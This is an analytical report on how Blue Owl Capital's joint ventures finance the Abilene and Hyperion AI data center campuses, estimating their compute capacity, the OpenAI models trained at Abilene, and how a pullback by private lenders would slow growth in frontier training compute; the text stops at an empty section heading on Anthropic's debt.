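# Blue Owl Capital's data center deals and the growth of frontier AI compute

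## How do Blue Owl's deals pay for AI data centers?

Blue Owl Capital is an asset manager based in New York. Its funds use investors' money to lend to companies, buy stakes in private businesses and own property. The property includes shares in two of the largest AI data center campuses: Abilene in Texas, which OpenAI uses, and Hyperion in Louisiana, which Meta is building for its own models. Companies train and run advanced AI on the chips in campuses like these, so funding for the campuses affects how fast AI can grow. It also matters for compute governance, which means overseeing AI development through the chips and data centers it needs.

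Blue Owl managed $319.0 billion at the end of March 2026, according to Morningstar's *Blue Owl Capital Inc*. About half of that, $158.1 billion, was in its credit business. The firm is best known for private credit, which consists of loans and privately placed debt that investment funds and insurers supply in place of banks or public bond markets. Another $89.4 billion was in real estate and other real assets, and $71.5 billion was in private equity. Institutions supplied 68% of the money and wealthy individuals 32%. Blue Owl's quarterly filing of May 2026 shows that the total includes debt its funds have not yet drawn and money investors have promised but not yet paid in, so not all of it is cash the firm could spend immediately (Blue Owl, 2026).

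A company as profitable as Meta could pay for a data center itself, and until recently the big technology companies did. In *Meta’s $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street’s hottest new*, Goldman (2025) quotes Sean McDevitt of the consultancy Arthur D. Little, who compares the change to taking out a mortgage, because a buyer who borrows can afford a bigger house. McDevitt's firm advised Meta on Hyperion, so he is not a neutral source, but Meta's accounts partly support him. Meta earned $26.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At the end of that quarter, Meta (2026) reported $237.67 billion of contracts that it could not cancel, mostly for cloud capacity, servers, data centers and consumer hardware, and a further $182.88 billion of leases that had not yet begun. These commitments fall due over many years, but they are large even compared with Meta's profits. Meta's stated reasons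 for using outside financing are speed and flexibility, which Meta (2026) repeated when announcing a similar venture with BlackRock, another asset manager, for a campus in El Paso.

The deals run through a special purpose vehicle, a company created for one project that keeps its assets, contracts and debts separate from its sponsors' accounts. Blue Owl's funds and their partners put in some of the money as owners, and lenders supply the rest. The vehicle builds the data center and rents it out, and the rent pays the lenders first and the owners afterwards. No rent comes in during construction, which makes the lead time (the time between committing to a project and having usable computing capacity) expensive. If a loan falls due before the rent has paid it off, the vehicle depends on refinancing, which means replacing the loan with a new one on whatever terms the market then offers. Lenders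 who doubt that a tenant will keep paying may ask for a backstop, which is a stronger company's promise to cover part of their losses if the tenant or borrower stops paying.

### Abilene

Blue Owl's funds invested in the Abilene data center through a $3.4 billion joint venture with Crusoe, which develops data centers and their power supply. The venture was to build 206 megawatts (MW) of capacity, according to *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing for Development*, an announcement by Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that represented Blue Owl. JPMorgan Chase arranged a $2.3 billion construction loan, about two-thirds of the $3.4 billion. Primary Digital Infrastructure, a data center investment firm, helped put the deal together, and Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development* (2025) lists it as a partner in the venture.

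In May 2025, four months after that loan, the partners expanded the project to eight buildings and 1.2 gigawatts (GW), and the venture to $15 billion. A group of lenders led by JPMorgan lent another $7.1 billion. If the two loans are all the debt, they cover $9.4 billion, or 63% of the total, and the owners must provide the other $5.6 billion or so.

The original plan's 206 MW is IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computers themselves. The 1.2 GW figure is the supply for the whole site, including cooling and other overhead, so comparing the two makes the growth look sixfold. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts IT power at 103 MW per building. That comes to 824 MW across eight buildings, four times the original plan.

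Accounts also differ on what the $15 billion covers. Commercial Observer ties it to the six-building second phase, while Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* ties it to all eight buildings and 300 MW of on-site power generation. The law firm's version fits the costs better. The first two buildings cost $16.5 million per megawatt of IT power. At $15 billion, all eight buildings would cost $18.2 million per megawatt, while six would cost $24.3 million, and nothing in the plans explains such a large increase.

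The venture leases the whole campus to Oracle, the software and cloud company, which owns the chips inside and provides the computing to OpenAI. Oracle has the same role at most sites of Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, although Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists two where the Japanese investor SoftBank will own the hardware. OpenAI pays Oracle for computing, Oracle pays rent to the venture, and the venture pays its lenders. The lenders are therefore concerned first with Oracle's ability to pay, and OpenAI's ability to pay matters to them mainly because it affects Oracle.

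Kirkland & Ellis describes the lease as "long-term" but does not give its length. The website gentic.news puts it at 15 years, which would be ordinary for a building of this kind, but neither Oracle nor the venture has confirmed that figure.

### Hyperion

Meta will rent the whole Hyperion campus for its own use, directly from the owners. Meta (2025) announced in October 2025 that funds managed by Blue Owl would own 80% of the campus and Meta 20%, and that each side would pay its share of about $27 billion in development costs. That sum covers buildings and long-lived equipment for power, cooling and connectivity. Meta manages the construction and will manage the finished property.

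Meta put land and unfinished construction into the venture, and Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash. The venture then paid Meta about $3 billion, even though the project still needed money. The payment may have brought Meta's stake down to 20%. If $7 billion bought 80% of the venture as it stood, the whole was worth $8.75 billion and Meta's 20% was worth $1.75 billion, close to the $1.83 billion at which Meta carried its stake at the end of 2025. Meta would then have contributed assets worth about $4.75 billion and taken back $3 billion.

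A few days before the announcement, Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Blue Owl Seal $30 Billion Private Capital Deal for AI* (2025) reported different figures: Morgan Stanley had arranged over $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity. Both sets of figures can be right, because Meta's $27 billion is the cost of developing the campus and Bloomberg's is the amount the vehicle borrowed. Blue Owl's 80% share of the development cost is only $21.6 billion, which leaves roughly $8 billion of the money raised for other purposes, most likely interest. Meta's leases start in 2029. Goldman reports that the bonds yielded 6.58% when the vehicle sold them. At that rate, interest on $27 billion of debt is nearly $1.8 billion a year, or between $5.7 billion and $7.5 billion before the rent begins. Fees and reserves could account for the remainder. This explanation is an inference from rounded totals, but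 the split between debt and equity hardly depends on it. Equity makes up less than a tenth of the money that Blue Owl's side raised, and the rest came from bond investors, including PIMCO and BlackRock.

Those investors received an unusual deal in return. Each lease lasts four years, and Meta can renew it for up to 20 years in total. The initial terms commit Meta to about $12.31 billion in rent. Four years of interest would use about $7.1 billion of that, and the remaining $5.2 billion would repay less than a fifth of the debt, even if the buildings cost nothing to run and the owners took no profit. Meta could then leave while close to $22 billion was still owed on the campus, which is in rural Louisiana and was designed by Meta for its own use.

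To make such debt saleable, Meta added a residual value guarantee, a tenant's promise to make a capped payment if it leaves and the property is then worth less than an agreed amount. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations. For each property there is a threshold, T. The thresholds add up to about $28 billion at first and decline over time. If Meta ends or does not renew a lease when the property's fair value is V, and certain other conditions hold, the most it can owe is

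payment = T − V, or zero if V is greater than T.

As a hypothetical example, suppose Meta leaves the whole campus when the thresholds have fallen to $22 billion. If the buildings are then worth $14 billion, a sale brings in that amount and Meta pays up to $8 billion more. If they are worth $25 billion, the sale covers the full $22 billion and Meta pays nothing. Either way, at least $22 billion is available for the debt.

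The bondholders are thus relying on Meta's credit whether Meta stays or leaves, and S&P rated the bonds A+ because of Meta's backing. But investors demanded a yield of 6.58%, which Goldman places closer to the range for high-yield, or "junk", bonds than an A+ rating would suggest. Some of the extra yield may compensate them for the deal's novelty and size, since it was the largest private debt offering ever, and some for the conditions attached to the guarantee. A direct promise by Meta to repay the debt would have been easier for lenders to value, but it would also have put the debt on Meta's balance sheet.

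Meta explains in its report for the quarter to March 31, 2026 how it keeps the venture's debt off its balance sheet. Under American accounting rules, a company must include a venture like this one in its own accounts if it directs the activities that most affect the venture's economic performance. Meta concluded that the most important decisions are about remarketing the campus, which means negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties, and that it does not control those decisions. It therefore records only its 20% stake, at $2.37 billion. It also records no liability for the guarantee, because it does not consider a payment probable. Meta does disclose a maximum exposure to loss of $45.99 billion, which combines the stake, the lease commitments, its future contributions to construction and the full guarantee.

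Meta acknowledges that the conclusion took "significant judgment", understandably, since Meta oversees construction, manages the property and may be the only tenant for 20 years. Remarketing matters only if Meta leaves, but the four-year lease makes that a real possibility, and most of the venture's value lies beyond those four years. The short lease gives Meta flexibility and also supports its accounting. The accounting treatment is material because Meta had $58.75 billion of long-term notes outstanding in March, and another $27 billion would have raised its long-term debt by nearly half.

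### Buildings and chips

So far, almost none of this money has been spent on chips. One can estimate how much of a campus Blue Owl's ventures pay for by comparing their size with Epoch AI's estimate of each site's full cost. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI bases these estimates on a single rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for the facility, land and utility works. The Louisiana figures are projections for the end of 2029 from Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026).

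| | Abilene | Hyperion |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 824 MW | 2,064 MW |
| Size of the venture | $15 billion | $27 billion |
| Full cost of the campus | $31.2 billion | $78.2 billion |
| Venture as a share of full cost | 48% | 35% |
| Facility, land and utilities at Epoch AI's rate | $9.9 billion | $24.8 billion |
| Servers and networks at Epoch AI's rate | $21.4 billion | $53.7 billion |
| Owner of the chips | Oracle | Meta |

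For Hyperion, Meta's figure of $27 billion and Epoch AI's estimate of $24.8 billion cover much the same things and differ by less than a tenth. Both are for the original design of about 2 GW. In July 2026 Meta raised the plan to 5 GW and more than $50 billion (Quartz, 2026), so the $27 billion should not be compared with the expanded campus. The new price also appears to leave out the chips, since 5 GW of IT power would cost $190 billion at Epoch AI's full rate. Under the original plan, Meta still has to find about $51 billion beyond the venture's share to pay for servers, chips and networks.

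The Abilene venture's total and Epoch AI's rate do not cover the same costs. The venture is about $5 billion larger than the rate allows for facility, land and utilities. The on-site power plant explains part of the excess, but to explain all of it the plant would have to cost about $17 million per megawatt, several times the usual price of gas-fired generation. The venture's total may also include financing costs. Epoch AI also applies the same rate everywhere and warns that real costs vary considerably with hardware prices, local labor and taxes. Subtracting the venture's total from Epoch AI's estimate for the whole site leaves $16.2 billion for Oracle's hardware, which is probably too low; applying the rate directly to the hardware gives $21.4 billion. SiliconANGLE (2025) cited reports of $40 billion of Nvidia chips at the site, which would reduce the venture's share of the total cost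 from 48% to about 27%. Under all of these estimates, Oracle pays for the hardware and recovers the cost through what it charges OpenAI.

Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI measures their combined computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, or 1.979 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second. Training compute, by contrast, is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A million H100-equivalents at full speed would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations in a day, though real training runs fall short of full speed.

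Long-term lenders have a reason to prefer lending against data center buildings rather than hardware, because hardware loses its value sooner and lenders need to be repaid before it does. In the first quarter of 2026, servers and network equipment made up only about 55% of the cost of the property Meta was depreciating, but 77% of its depreciation.

Blue Owl has nonetheless begun to finance chips. In August 2026, Blue Owl (2026) announced that its funds had led a $2.4 billion financing for IREN. IREN is converting its sites to AI, but it earned most of its revenue from Bitcoin mining in its last fiscal year. It will spend the money on Nvidia chips and related equipment for a campus at Mackenzie in British Columbia. Half of the financing is a secured loan and half is secured notes, and IREN draws the money in stages as the hardware arrives. PIMCO also took part (Brownell, 2026). According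 to The Energy Mag (2026), the interest rate is fixed at 9.0% and the financing covers 90% of the spending on chips, which implies total chip spending of about $2.7 billion.

The Energy Mag also describes a $3.6 billion chip financing that IREN obtained at 6.0% against a contract with Microsoft. IREN is borrowing for chips in both deals, but the Mackenzie chips will serve customers without an investment-grade credit rating. The three-percentage-point difference costs IREN about $72 million a year on $2.4 billion. The Microsoft-backed loan was even cheaper than the Hyperion bonds, although market rates may have moved in the ten months between the deals. The customer's credit seems to matter to these lenders at least as much as whether they are financing buildings or chips. The $2.4 billion is still less than 5% of what Epoch AI's rate implies for servers and networks at Hyperion alone.

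## How much computing power have the campuses delivered, and for which models?

By September 2026, the buildings that Blue Owl's venture owns at Abilene were supplying OpenAI with about 764,000 H100-equivalents, and the figure is probably close to a million now. OpenAI trained two flagship models there, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Hyperion had no computing capacity in late November 2026, so Meta has not yet trained any models there.

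### Abilene's growth

Crews began clearing land for the first two buildings at Abilene in May 2024. Epoch AI has used satellite images, regulatory filings and company announcements to work out when each building came into service.

| Date | Buildings in service | H100-equivalents | IT power | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 127,000 | 103 MW | Crusoe's announcement and satellite images |
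| December 2025 | 2 | 255,000 | 206 MW | Expected completion date in a state filing, consistent with images |
| May 2026 | 4 | 509,000 | 412 MW | Inference from the pace of construction |
| September 2026 | 6 | 764,000 | 618 MW | Oracle's remarks to investors |
| November 2026 | 8 | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | Inference from the pace of construction |

The September 2026 figure has the best support. Oracle told investors on a September 10 call that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, to its customer. Epoch AI takes "delivered" to mean that the chips were in place and ready to use, which is reasonable because Oracle owns the chips but not the buildings. The fifth and sixth buildings could have started up some weeks before the call, since the last images that show them unfinished are from late July.

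Dating the first building required more interpretation. Crusoe (2025) announced on September 30, 2025 that the first phase, which consists of two buildings, was "up and running". But satellite images from four days earlier showed trucks and construction equipment still around the second building, so Epoch AI counted only the first.

Images can also lead to overestimates. In mid-April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that four buildings were operating. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which is the capacity of two buildings. Epoch AI now estimates that the third and fourth buildings started operating around May 23, based on allowing another month after Oracle's post. For a few weeks, the best public estimate of the campus's capacity was therefore twice the real figure.

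The November 1 date for Building 8 is the least well supported. Epoch AI reasons that Building 8 looked in March 2026 much as Building 3 had the previous September, and that Building 3 then needed another seven months to enter service. But Epoch AI's revised date for Building 3 is late May, which makes the wait eight months and moves Building 8 to about November 18. On November 20 Oracle described the campus as "nearly complete", which fits the later date better and may mean some work was still left. A million H100-equivalents is a fair estimate for December 2026, but Oracle has confirmed only the six buildings.

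The chip count is also an estimate. Crusoe has disclosed that each building holds 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so eight buildings would hold 400,000. Epoch AI counts each of these chips as about 2.5 H100s. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also mentioned 400,000 when he described plans to bring more hardware online for OpenAI. His figure would support the estimate if he meant Abilene.

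### The models OpenAI trained there

OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) that it had trained GPT-5.5, then its newest model, at Abilene on Nvidia's GB200 systems. Only two buildings were in service at the time, with about 100,000 chips between them.

GPT-6 Astra followed on September 3. OpenAI said it trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) at its Stargate site in Texas, in its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Oracle identified the site in its November 20 statement as "Our Abilene campus, where Astra-6 was trained", evidently meaning GPT-6 Astra. Oracle had a motive to mention the campus's best-known product, because it was trying to reassure investors that it had the money to fulfill its OpenAI contract,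 but its statement agrees with OpenAI's September account.

The number of chips helps date the run. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs. The first two buildings hold about 100,000, so a larger run at Abilene needed chips from the third or fourth, which Epoch AI thinks came into service in late May. That leaves about 100 days before the release, minus the time OpenAI spent on extra safety testing, which slowed the launch. The run could have started earlier and lasted longer if Oracle handed over the new buildings one hall at a time. It would have used at least half of the roughly 200,000 chips in the four buildings.

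Neither company's account shows how much of the work on Astra was done at Abilene. Developers usually train a model in several stages, starting with pretraining on a very large amount of text and continuing with reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and its successful attempts are reinforced. They also run many smaller experiments beforehand. OpenAI could have done some of this work elsewhere and still have trained Astra "at Abilene" in the ordinary sense. For the first time, OpenAI also gave other models a significant role in supervising the training, and those models needed their own computing capacity.

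A single run may have used several sites. Oracle's network design for Abilene can connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs across multiple data centers, according to the company's announcement in AIwire's *Oracle Unveils Next-Gen Oracle Cloud Infrastructure Zettascale10 Cluster for AI* (2025). This does not show that OpenAI used that capability for Astra.

### Abilene's place in OpenAI's total capacity

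OpenAI said in April 2026 that it had secured more than 10 GW of capacity in the United States. Abilene's 1.2 GW is less than an eighth of that, but most of the 10 GW did not exist yet. Of the seven Stargate sites Epoch AI surveyed that month, only Abilene was operating. Together the seven should eventually have over 9 GW, enough for about 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly the computing power of all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. A finished Abilene would supply about a twentieth of that computing power.

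Abilene's share of the computing that OpenAI uses today must be much larger than a twentieth, but it is hard to determine. OpenAI trained models and served ChatGPT's users before Abilene opened, so it has substantial capacity elsewhere. Ownership records would not help, because Oracle owns the chips at Abilene, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity that OpenAI and four other developers use, whoever owns it.

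Abilene has probably been supplying a rising share of OpenAI's computing power. Its capacity grew eightfold in about 14 months, while, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, OpenAI's spending on computing is growing about threefold a year. Abilene's share should start to fall now that the campus is almost full. Oracle expects to hand over the first racks of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips within weeks at its next OpenAI campus, in Shackelford County, Texas. Epoch AI projects that Shackelford will reach 4.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, four times Abilene's capacity.

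In September 2025 OpenAI announced an expansion of Abilene on a neighboring site that would draw another 600 MW, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025). OpenAI and Oracle abandoned the expansion in March 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* attributes the decision to failed financing negotiations and to winter weather that disrupted some of the liquid cooling.

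Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect", but the parts of its rebuttal that appear in Capacity's *Oracle and OpenAI abandon Texas AI data centre expansion* don't address whether the expansion was dropped. In them, Oracle said that two buildings were fully operational, the rest of the campus was on schedule, and it had finished leasing another 4.5 GW for OpenAI. Sachin Katti, who works on infrastructure at OpenAI, confirmed in a post quoted by Digital Today that OpenAI had considered expanding at Abilene and decided to put the capacity elsewhere. His explanation does not rule out a financing problem, since a failed negotiation would be a good reason to build somewhere else.

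Microsoft then partnered with Crusoe to take over the adjacent site. Epoch AI puts both that site and the expansion OpenAI gave up at 900 MW. The smaller figure of 600 MW may be IT power, because 600 MW of IT power would require about 870 MW in total at the existing campus's ratio. If so, Microsoft took over essentially the whole planned expansion. None of this affected the eight buildings in Blue Owl's venture.

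### Hyperion

Epoch AI, which bases its estimated start date on the power supply, expects no computing capacity at Hyperion until the end of 2028. Satellite images from September 2026 already showed three of the nine main buildings complete, with their cooling nearly installed, and most of the others well advanced. Only the ninth was still an outline on the ground. The utility Entergy Louisiana plans to finish two gas plants next to the campus, with a combined 1,508 MW, by the end of 2028. Epoch AI expects all nine buildings to be operating by then, with 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Another gas plant at a nearby site should raise the total to 5.2 million by the end of 2029.

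In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Hyperion to reach about 5 million H100-equivalents in late 2027 or early 2028, so the projection has slipped by about two years. The new dates follow the gas plants' schedule and are consistent with Meta's leases, which begin in 2029. Meta's expansion of the plan does not explain the delay, because Epoch AI's projection still covers only the original campus. The venture was not waiting for money either, since its financing closed in October 2025.

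Some of Hyperion's buildings could start earlier than Epoch AI projects. The projection jumps from zero to 1,117 MW in one step, but Meta could begin using finished buildings before the gas plants are ready if Entergy can supply part of that power from the existing grid. Abilene's first building was in service 16 months after land clearing began, while Hyperion is on course to take four years.

The 5.2 million figure also depends on chips that Meta has not yet installed. Hyperion would have 2.5 times Abilene's IT power but five times its computing capacity, because Epoch AI assumes the chips of 2028 and 2029 will do about twice as much computing per watt as Abilene's. With chips like Abilene's, the same buildings would hold about 2.6 million H100-equivalents.

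Meta trained its current models outside Hyperion, which was still a construction site when Meta announced an update to its leading models in the same week that OpenAI released Astra. Epoch AI describes Hyperion as Meta's next flagship cluster after Prometheus, in Ohio, so Meta's largest recent training runs most likely took place at Prometheus. This does not establish where Meta trained any particular model, especially since it also rents cloud capacity.

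### The largest training run each campus could support

A rough calculation converts these capacities into training compute:

training compute = number of H100-equivalents × operations per second × utilization × seconds

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, or about half its eight-bit speed. Real runs achieve only a share of this theoretical speed, called utilization, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. At 35% utilization, each H100-equivalent contributes 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP over a 90-day run (about 7.8 million seconds).

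| | H100-equivalents | Training compute over 90 days | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, first two buildings | 255,000 | 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.4 times |
| Abilene, all eight buildings | 1,019,000 | 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5.5 times |
| Hyperion, original plan | 5,240,000 | 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 29 times |

Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the largest training run known to Epoch AI, at approximately 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Astra has probably overtaken it. At the same utilization, a run on 100,000 of Abilene's chips would pass Grok 4's total after about 65 days. OpenAI used more than 100,000, but the length of its run is unknown.

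The table's figures are upper limits because they assume a developer devotes an entire campus to one model for three months. In practice, the same chips also run experiments and serve users. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) makes a similar conversion and notes that larger data centers let developers increase the number and size of their experiments as well as their final runs. Astra's run may have needed little more than a quarter of the chips a complete Abilene campus would hold.

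These ceilings apply to a single campus rather than a whole company. A developer could exceed them by training for longer or combining several sites. Doing part of the work in eight-bit arithmetic would also raise them by up to a factor of two.

Even these ceilings are modest given that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If growth continued at that rate from Grok 4 in mid-2025, the largest training runs would use about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026. At that time, Abilene could have supplied only 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days from its first four buildings. Training runs would reach Hyperion's ceiling in the second half of 2027, more than two years before the campus is due to be finished. Grok 4 may have been unusually large for its date, in which case runs would reach these sizes somewhat later. But if growth continues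 at anything like this rate, Hyperion's original buildings will be too small for the largest runs by the time Meta can use all of them, unless Meta trains for longer or links them to other sites.

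## Would training compute grow more slowly if private lenders withdrew?

One lender's withdrawal would barely slow the growth of training compute, and a moderate rise in interest rates would delay it by only days. If private lenders as a group stopped lending, growth would slow noticeably, though only after a year or more. The slowdown would be greatest for companies that cannot pay for data centers out of profits.

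### One lender declines: Blue Owl in Michigan

In October 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and the developer Related Digital announced a campus of more than 1 GW in Saline Township, Michigan. Blue Owl, the main backer of Oracle's largest US sites, discussed funding it, but the talks had broken down by December. A source cited in Business Recorder's *Oracle data center plan hit as Blue Owl walks* (2025), a Reuters report, said Blue Owl considered the leases less favorable than those in its earlier Oracle deals. In Axios' *Why Oracle keeps sparking AI-bubble fears* (2025), a person familiar with the matter said Blue Owl also disliked the debt terms and worried about delays. The worry about delays was reasonable because township officials had at first rejected the rezoning the project needed. Bisnow's *Related, Oracle Finalizing $16B Data Center Financing Deal* reports that Blackstone, another asset manager,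 paused its own talks until the township reached an agreement.

Oracle gave a different account. Its spokesman said that Related Digital had picked "the best equity partner from a competitive group of options", which was not Blue Owl, and that final negotiations were on schedule (Carmody, *Developers dispute that financing for Michigan data center project is "in limbo"*). Related Digital called reports that Blue Owl had walked away "unequivocally false". Both sides agree that Blue Owl was not funding the project but disagree about who turned down whom.

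Later events support parts of the first account. According to Bisnow, lenders demanded changes to the lease so that Oracle would have to pay even for capacity it did not use, so Blue Owl was not alone in finding the lease weak. Oracle's mention of final negotiations also looks optimistic, since Bloomberg's *Blackstone Weighs Bigger Role for Oracle’s Michigan Data Center* (2026) reported six weeks later that Blackstone was still considering how much to commit and that other investors had balked.

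Related Digital (2026) announced $16 billion of financing on April 24, 2026, and the deal closed on April 30, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), the developer's law firm. Blackstone invested about $2 billion of equity, half of what it had first considered. The other $14 billion came from bonds. The bond manager PIMCO bought about $10 billion of them, according to *Oracle data centre US$16 bil financing gets over the line* (Barbuscia, Mutua and Wong).

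According to CRE Daily's *Pimco Dictates Terms on Oracle Data Center Debt Deal*, Bank of America had favored shorter, cheaper debt but struggled to sell enough of it, and PIMCO used its position to hold out for long-dated bonds that matched Oracle's lease. The bonds pay 7.5% and fall due in 2045. The Next Web's *Oracle needed the world’s biggest bond fund* describes six years of interest-only payments followed by 13 years of repayment. If the repayments are level, total interest comes to about $15 billion, slightly more than the sum borrowed. The rate is 0.9 percentage points higher than on Meta's Hyperion bonds, a difference of about $130 million a year on $14 billion. Blue Owl's departure explains little of that gap, since Oracle has a weaker credit rating than Meta and market rates may have moved.

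The project shows no clear delay. OpenAI had expected construction to begin in early 2026, and Arámburo reports that it started in February, before the financing closed. Oracle (2026) reports that by June 1 all the buildings were under construction and the first of three data center buildings was nearly complete. Bridge Michigan, reporting from the groundbreaking that day, expected the campus to be complete at the end of 2027 and to start operating in early 2028. An earlier local report also put the end of construction in 2027. However, DBusiness' *Related Digital’s $16B Saline Township Data Center is Walbridge’s Largest Project Ever* gives 2029 as the opening date, so the project could still be delayed.

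The Michigan project therefore found a replacement lender, but on stricter terms and after about four more months of negotiation. PIMCO took roughly 70% of the bonds. If it had also refused, the developer would have needed several smaller investors to accept a deal that Bank of America had already found hard to sell.

### Borrowing becomes dearer

An extra percentage point of interest on $27 billion, the size of the Hyperion venture, costs $270 million a year. That is 0.35% of the $78.2 billion that the whole campus, including chips, would cost at Epoch AI's rate.

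It is more informative to compare the extra interest with the campus's yearly cost. Suppose the servers and networks last five years and everything else lasts 20. The campus would then lose about $12 billion of value a year, and interest at the existing rate would add $1.8 billion. Another $270 million in interest would raise that yearly cost by 2%, excluding electricity. A company with a fixed budget would get about 2% less computing capacity. Training compute that grows fivefold a year grows by 2% in four or five days.

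Even a severe increase looks manageable on this measure. In January 2026, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen found that spreads on Oracle-linked projects had risen by as much as 4.5 percentage points above the usual rates, according to Bisnow. That increase on $27 billion would add $1.2 billion a year, or about 9% of Hyperion's yearly cost, which is equivalent to roughly three weeks of growth. The effect would be larger for a company that also borrows to buy chips, because each percentage point on the full $78.2 billion would add $782 million a year, or nearly 6% of the yearly cost.

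The arithmetic assumes that borrowers can always find a lender at the higher price. In Michigan, investors also offered less money and demanded different contracts. Very high rates can deter lenders by making default more likely, so a steep enough rise in the cost of debt leads to a shortage of lending.

### Lenders stop as a group

Only part of the fivefold annual growth in training compute requires more money. Epoch AI estimates that developers have lengthened their training runs by a factor of 1.4 a year. Chips have also become cheaper for the work they do, with performance per dollar rising 1.49-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Dividing these out leaves a factor of about 2.4:

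5 ≈ 1.4 (longer runs) × 1.49 (cheaper computation) × 2.4 (everything else)

"Everything else" is mostly higher spending on chips and data centers, plus developers' use of a larger share of their chips for a single run. Epoch AI's separate estimate that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year is consistent with this, since the factors for longer runs and "everything else" multiply to about 3.4. Using an older estimate of 1.35 for cheaper computation would raise the "everything else" factor to 2.6.

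Epoch AI has also divided the growth since 2018 into increases in the number of chips (1.7-fold a year), training time (1.5-fold) and the speed of each chip (1.4-fold). That breakdown is less useful here because faster chips usually cost more, so part of the gain in speed comes from higher spending.

The table illustrates how much training compute would grow over three years if only some of these sources continued. It is not a forecast.

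| Sources of growth that continue | Growth per year | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| All of them, at recent rates | 5.0 times | 125 times |
| Longer runs, cheaper computation and 16% more spending a year | 2.4 times | 14 times |
| Longer runs and cheaper computation | 2.1 times | 9 times |
| Cheaper computation alone | 1.5 times | 3.3 times |

Forecasts that extend the fivefold trend thus assume that spending will keep multiplying. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by an international group of experts, makes its own projection conditional on sustained investment.

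*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI-related capital spending will rise from about $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. This averages 16% a year, the figure used in the table, and is far below the 2.4-fold growth that the trend requires. Developers could partly offset the shortfall by using more of their chips for their largest runs, but on Goldman Sachs' numbers growth in training compute would slow considerably even if no lender withdrew. A withdrawal could therefore account for only part of the gap between 125-fold and 9-fold growth.

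Training runs also cannot keep getting longer. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. On current trends, the longest runs would reach that limit around 2027 (plausible range 2025 to 2029). After that, fivefold growth would require the remaining factor to rise from 2.4 to about 3.4. The trend would then depend more on financing, when the sums needed are largest.

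The effect of a withdrawal would depend on how much of the spending private lenders now provide. EconoTimes' *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* puts AI debt issued in 2026 by late October at $489 billion, equal to 64% of Goldman Sachs' estimate of the year's spending. The two totals may not cover the same things. Some of the debt probably pays for later years, and banks and public bond markets supply part of it, so private lenders' share is likely well under half. If half of the spending disappeared, a deliberately high assumption, and the largest training run were half the size it would otherwise have been, the delay would be about five months at fivefold annual growth. Growth would slow for longer if spending could then rise only as fast as companies' own revenue.

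Companies with large profits, such as Meta, could replace much of the lost debt. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Axios that Microsoft, Amazon and Google were in the best position, and that the risky borrowers were Oracle, the data center company CoreWeave and, to some extent, OpenAI. The fivefold trend tracks the largest training runs by any developer, so it would slow only as much as the best-funded developer did. If private lenders withdrew, the effect might be greater on which company leads than on the size of the leading model.

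The effect would also depend on why lenders withdrew. If they had lost money elsewhere, such as on software loans, profitable technology companies would still have reason to build. If AI revenue had disappointed, those companies would probably cut their own budgets, and shareholders would be no more willing than lenders to provide the missing money. Training compute would then grow more slowly even if more credit were available.

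In either case, the largest training runs would not shrink immediately. A new data center takes one to two years to build, and a very large one up to three, according to Epoch AI. Projects that are already funded, including Michigan and Hyperion, would continue to add capacity through 2028 and 2029. If lenders stopped in early 2027, this would mostly affect training runs in 2028 and later.

### Anthropic's $50 billion of debt

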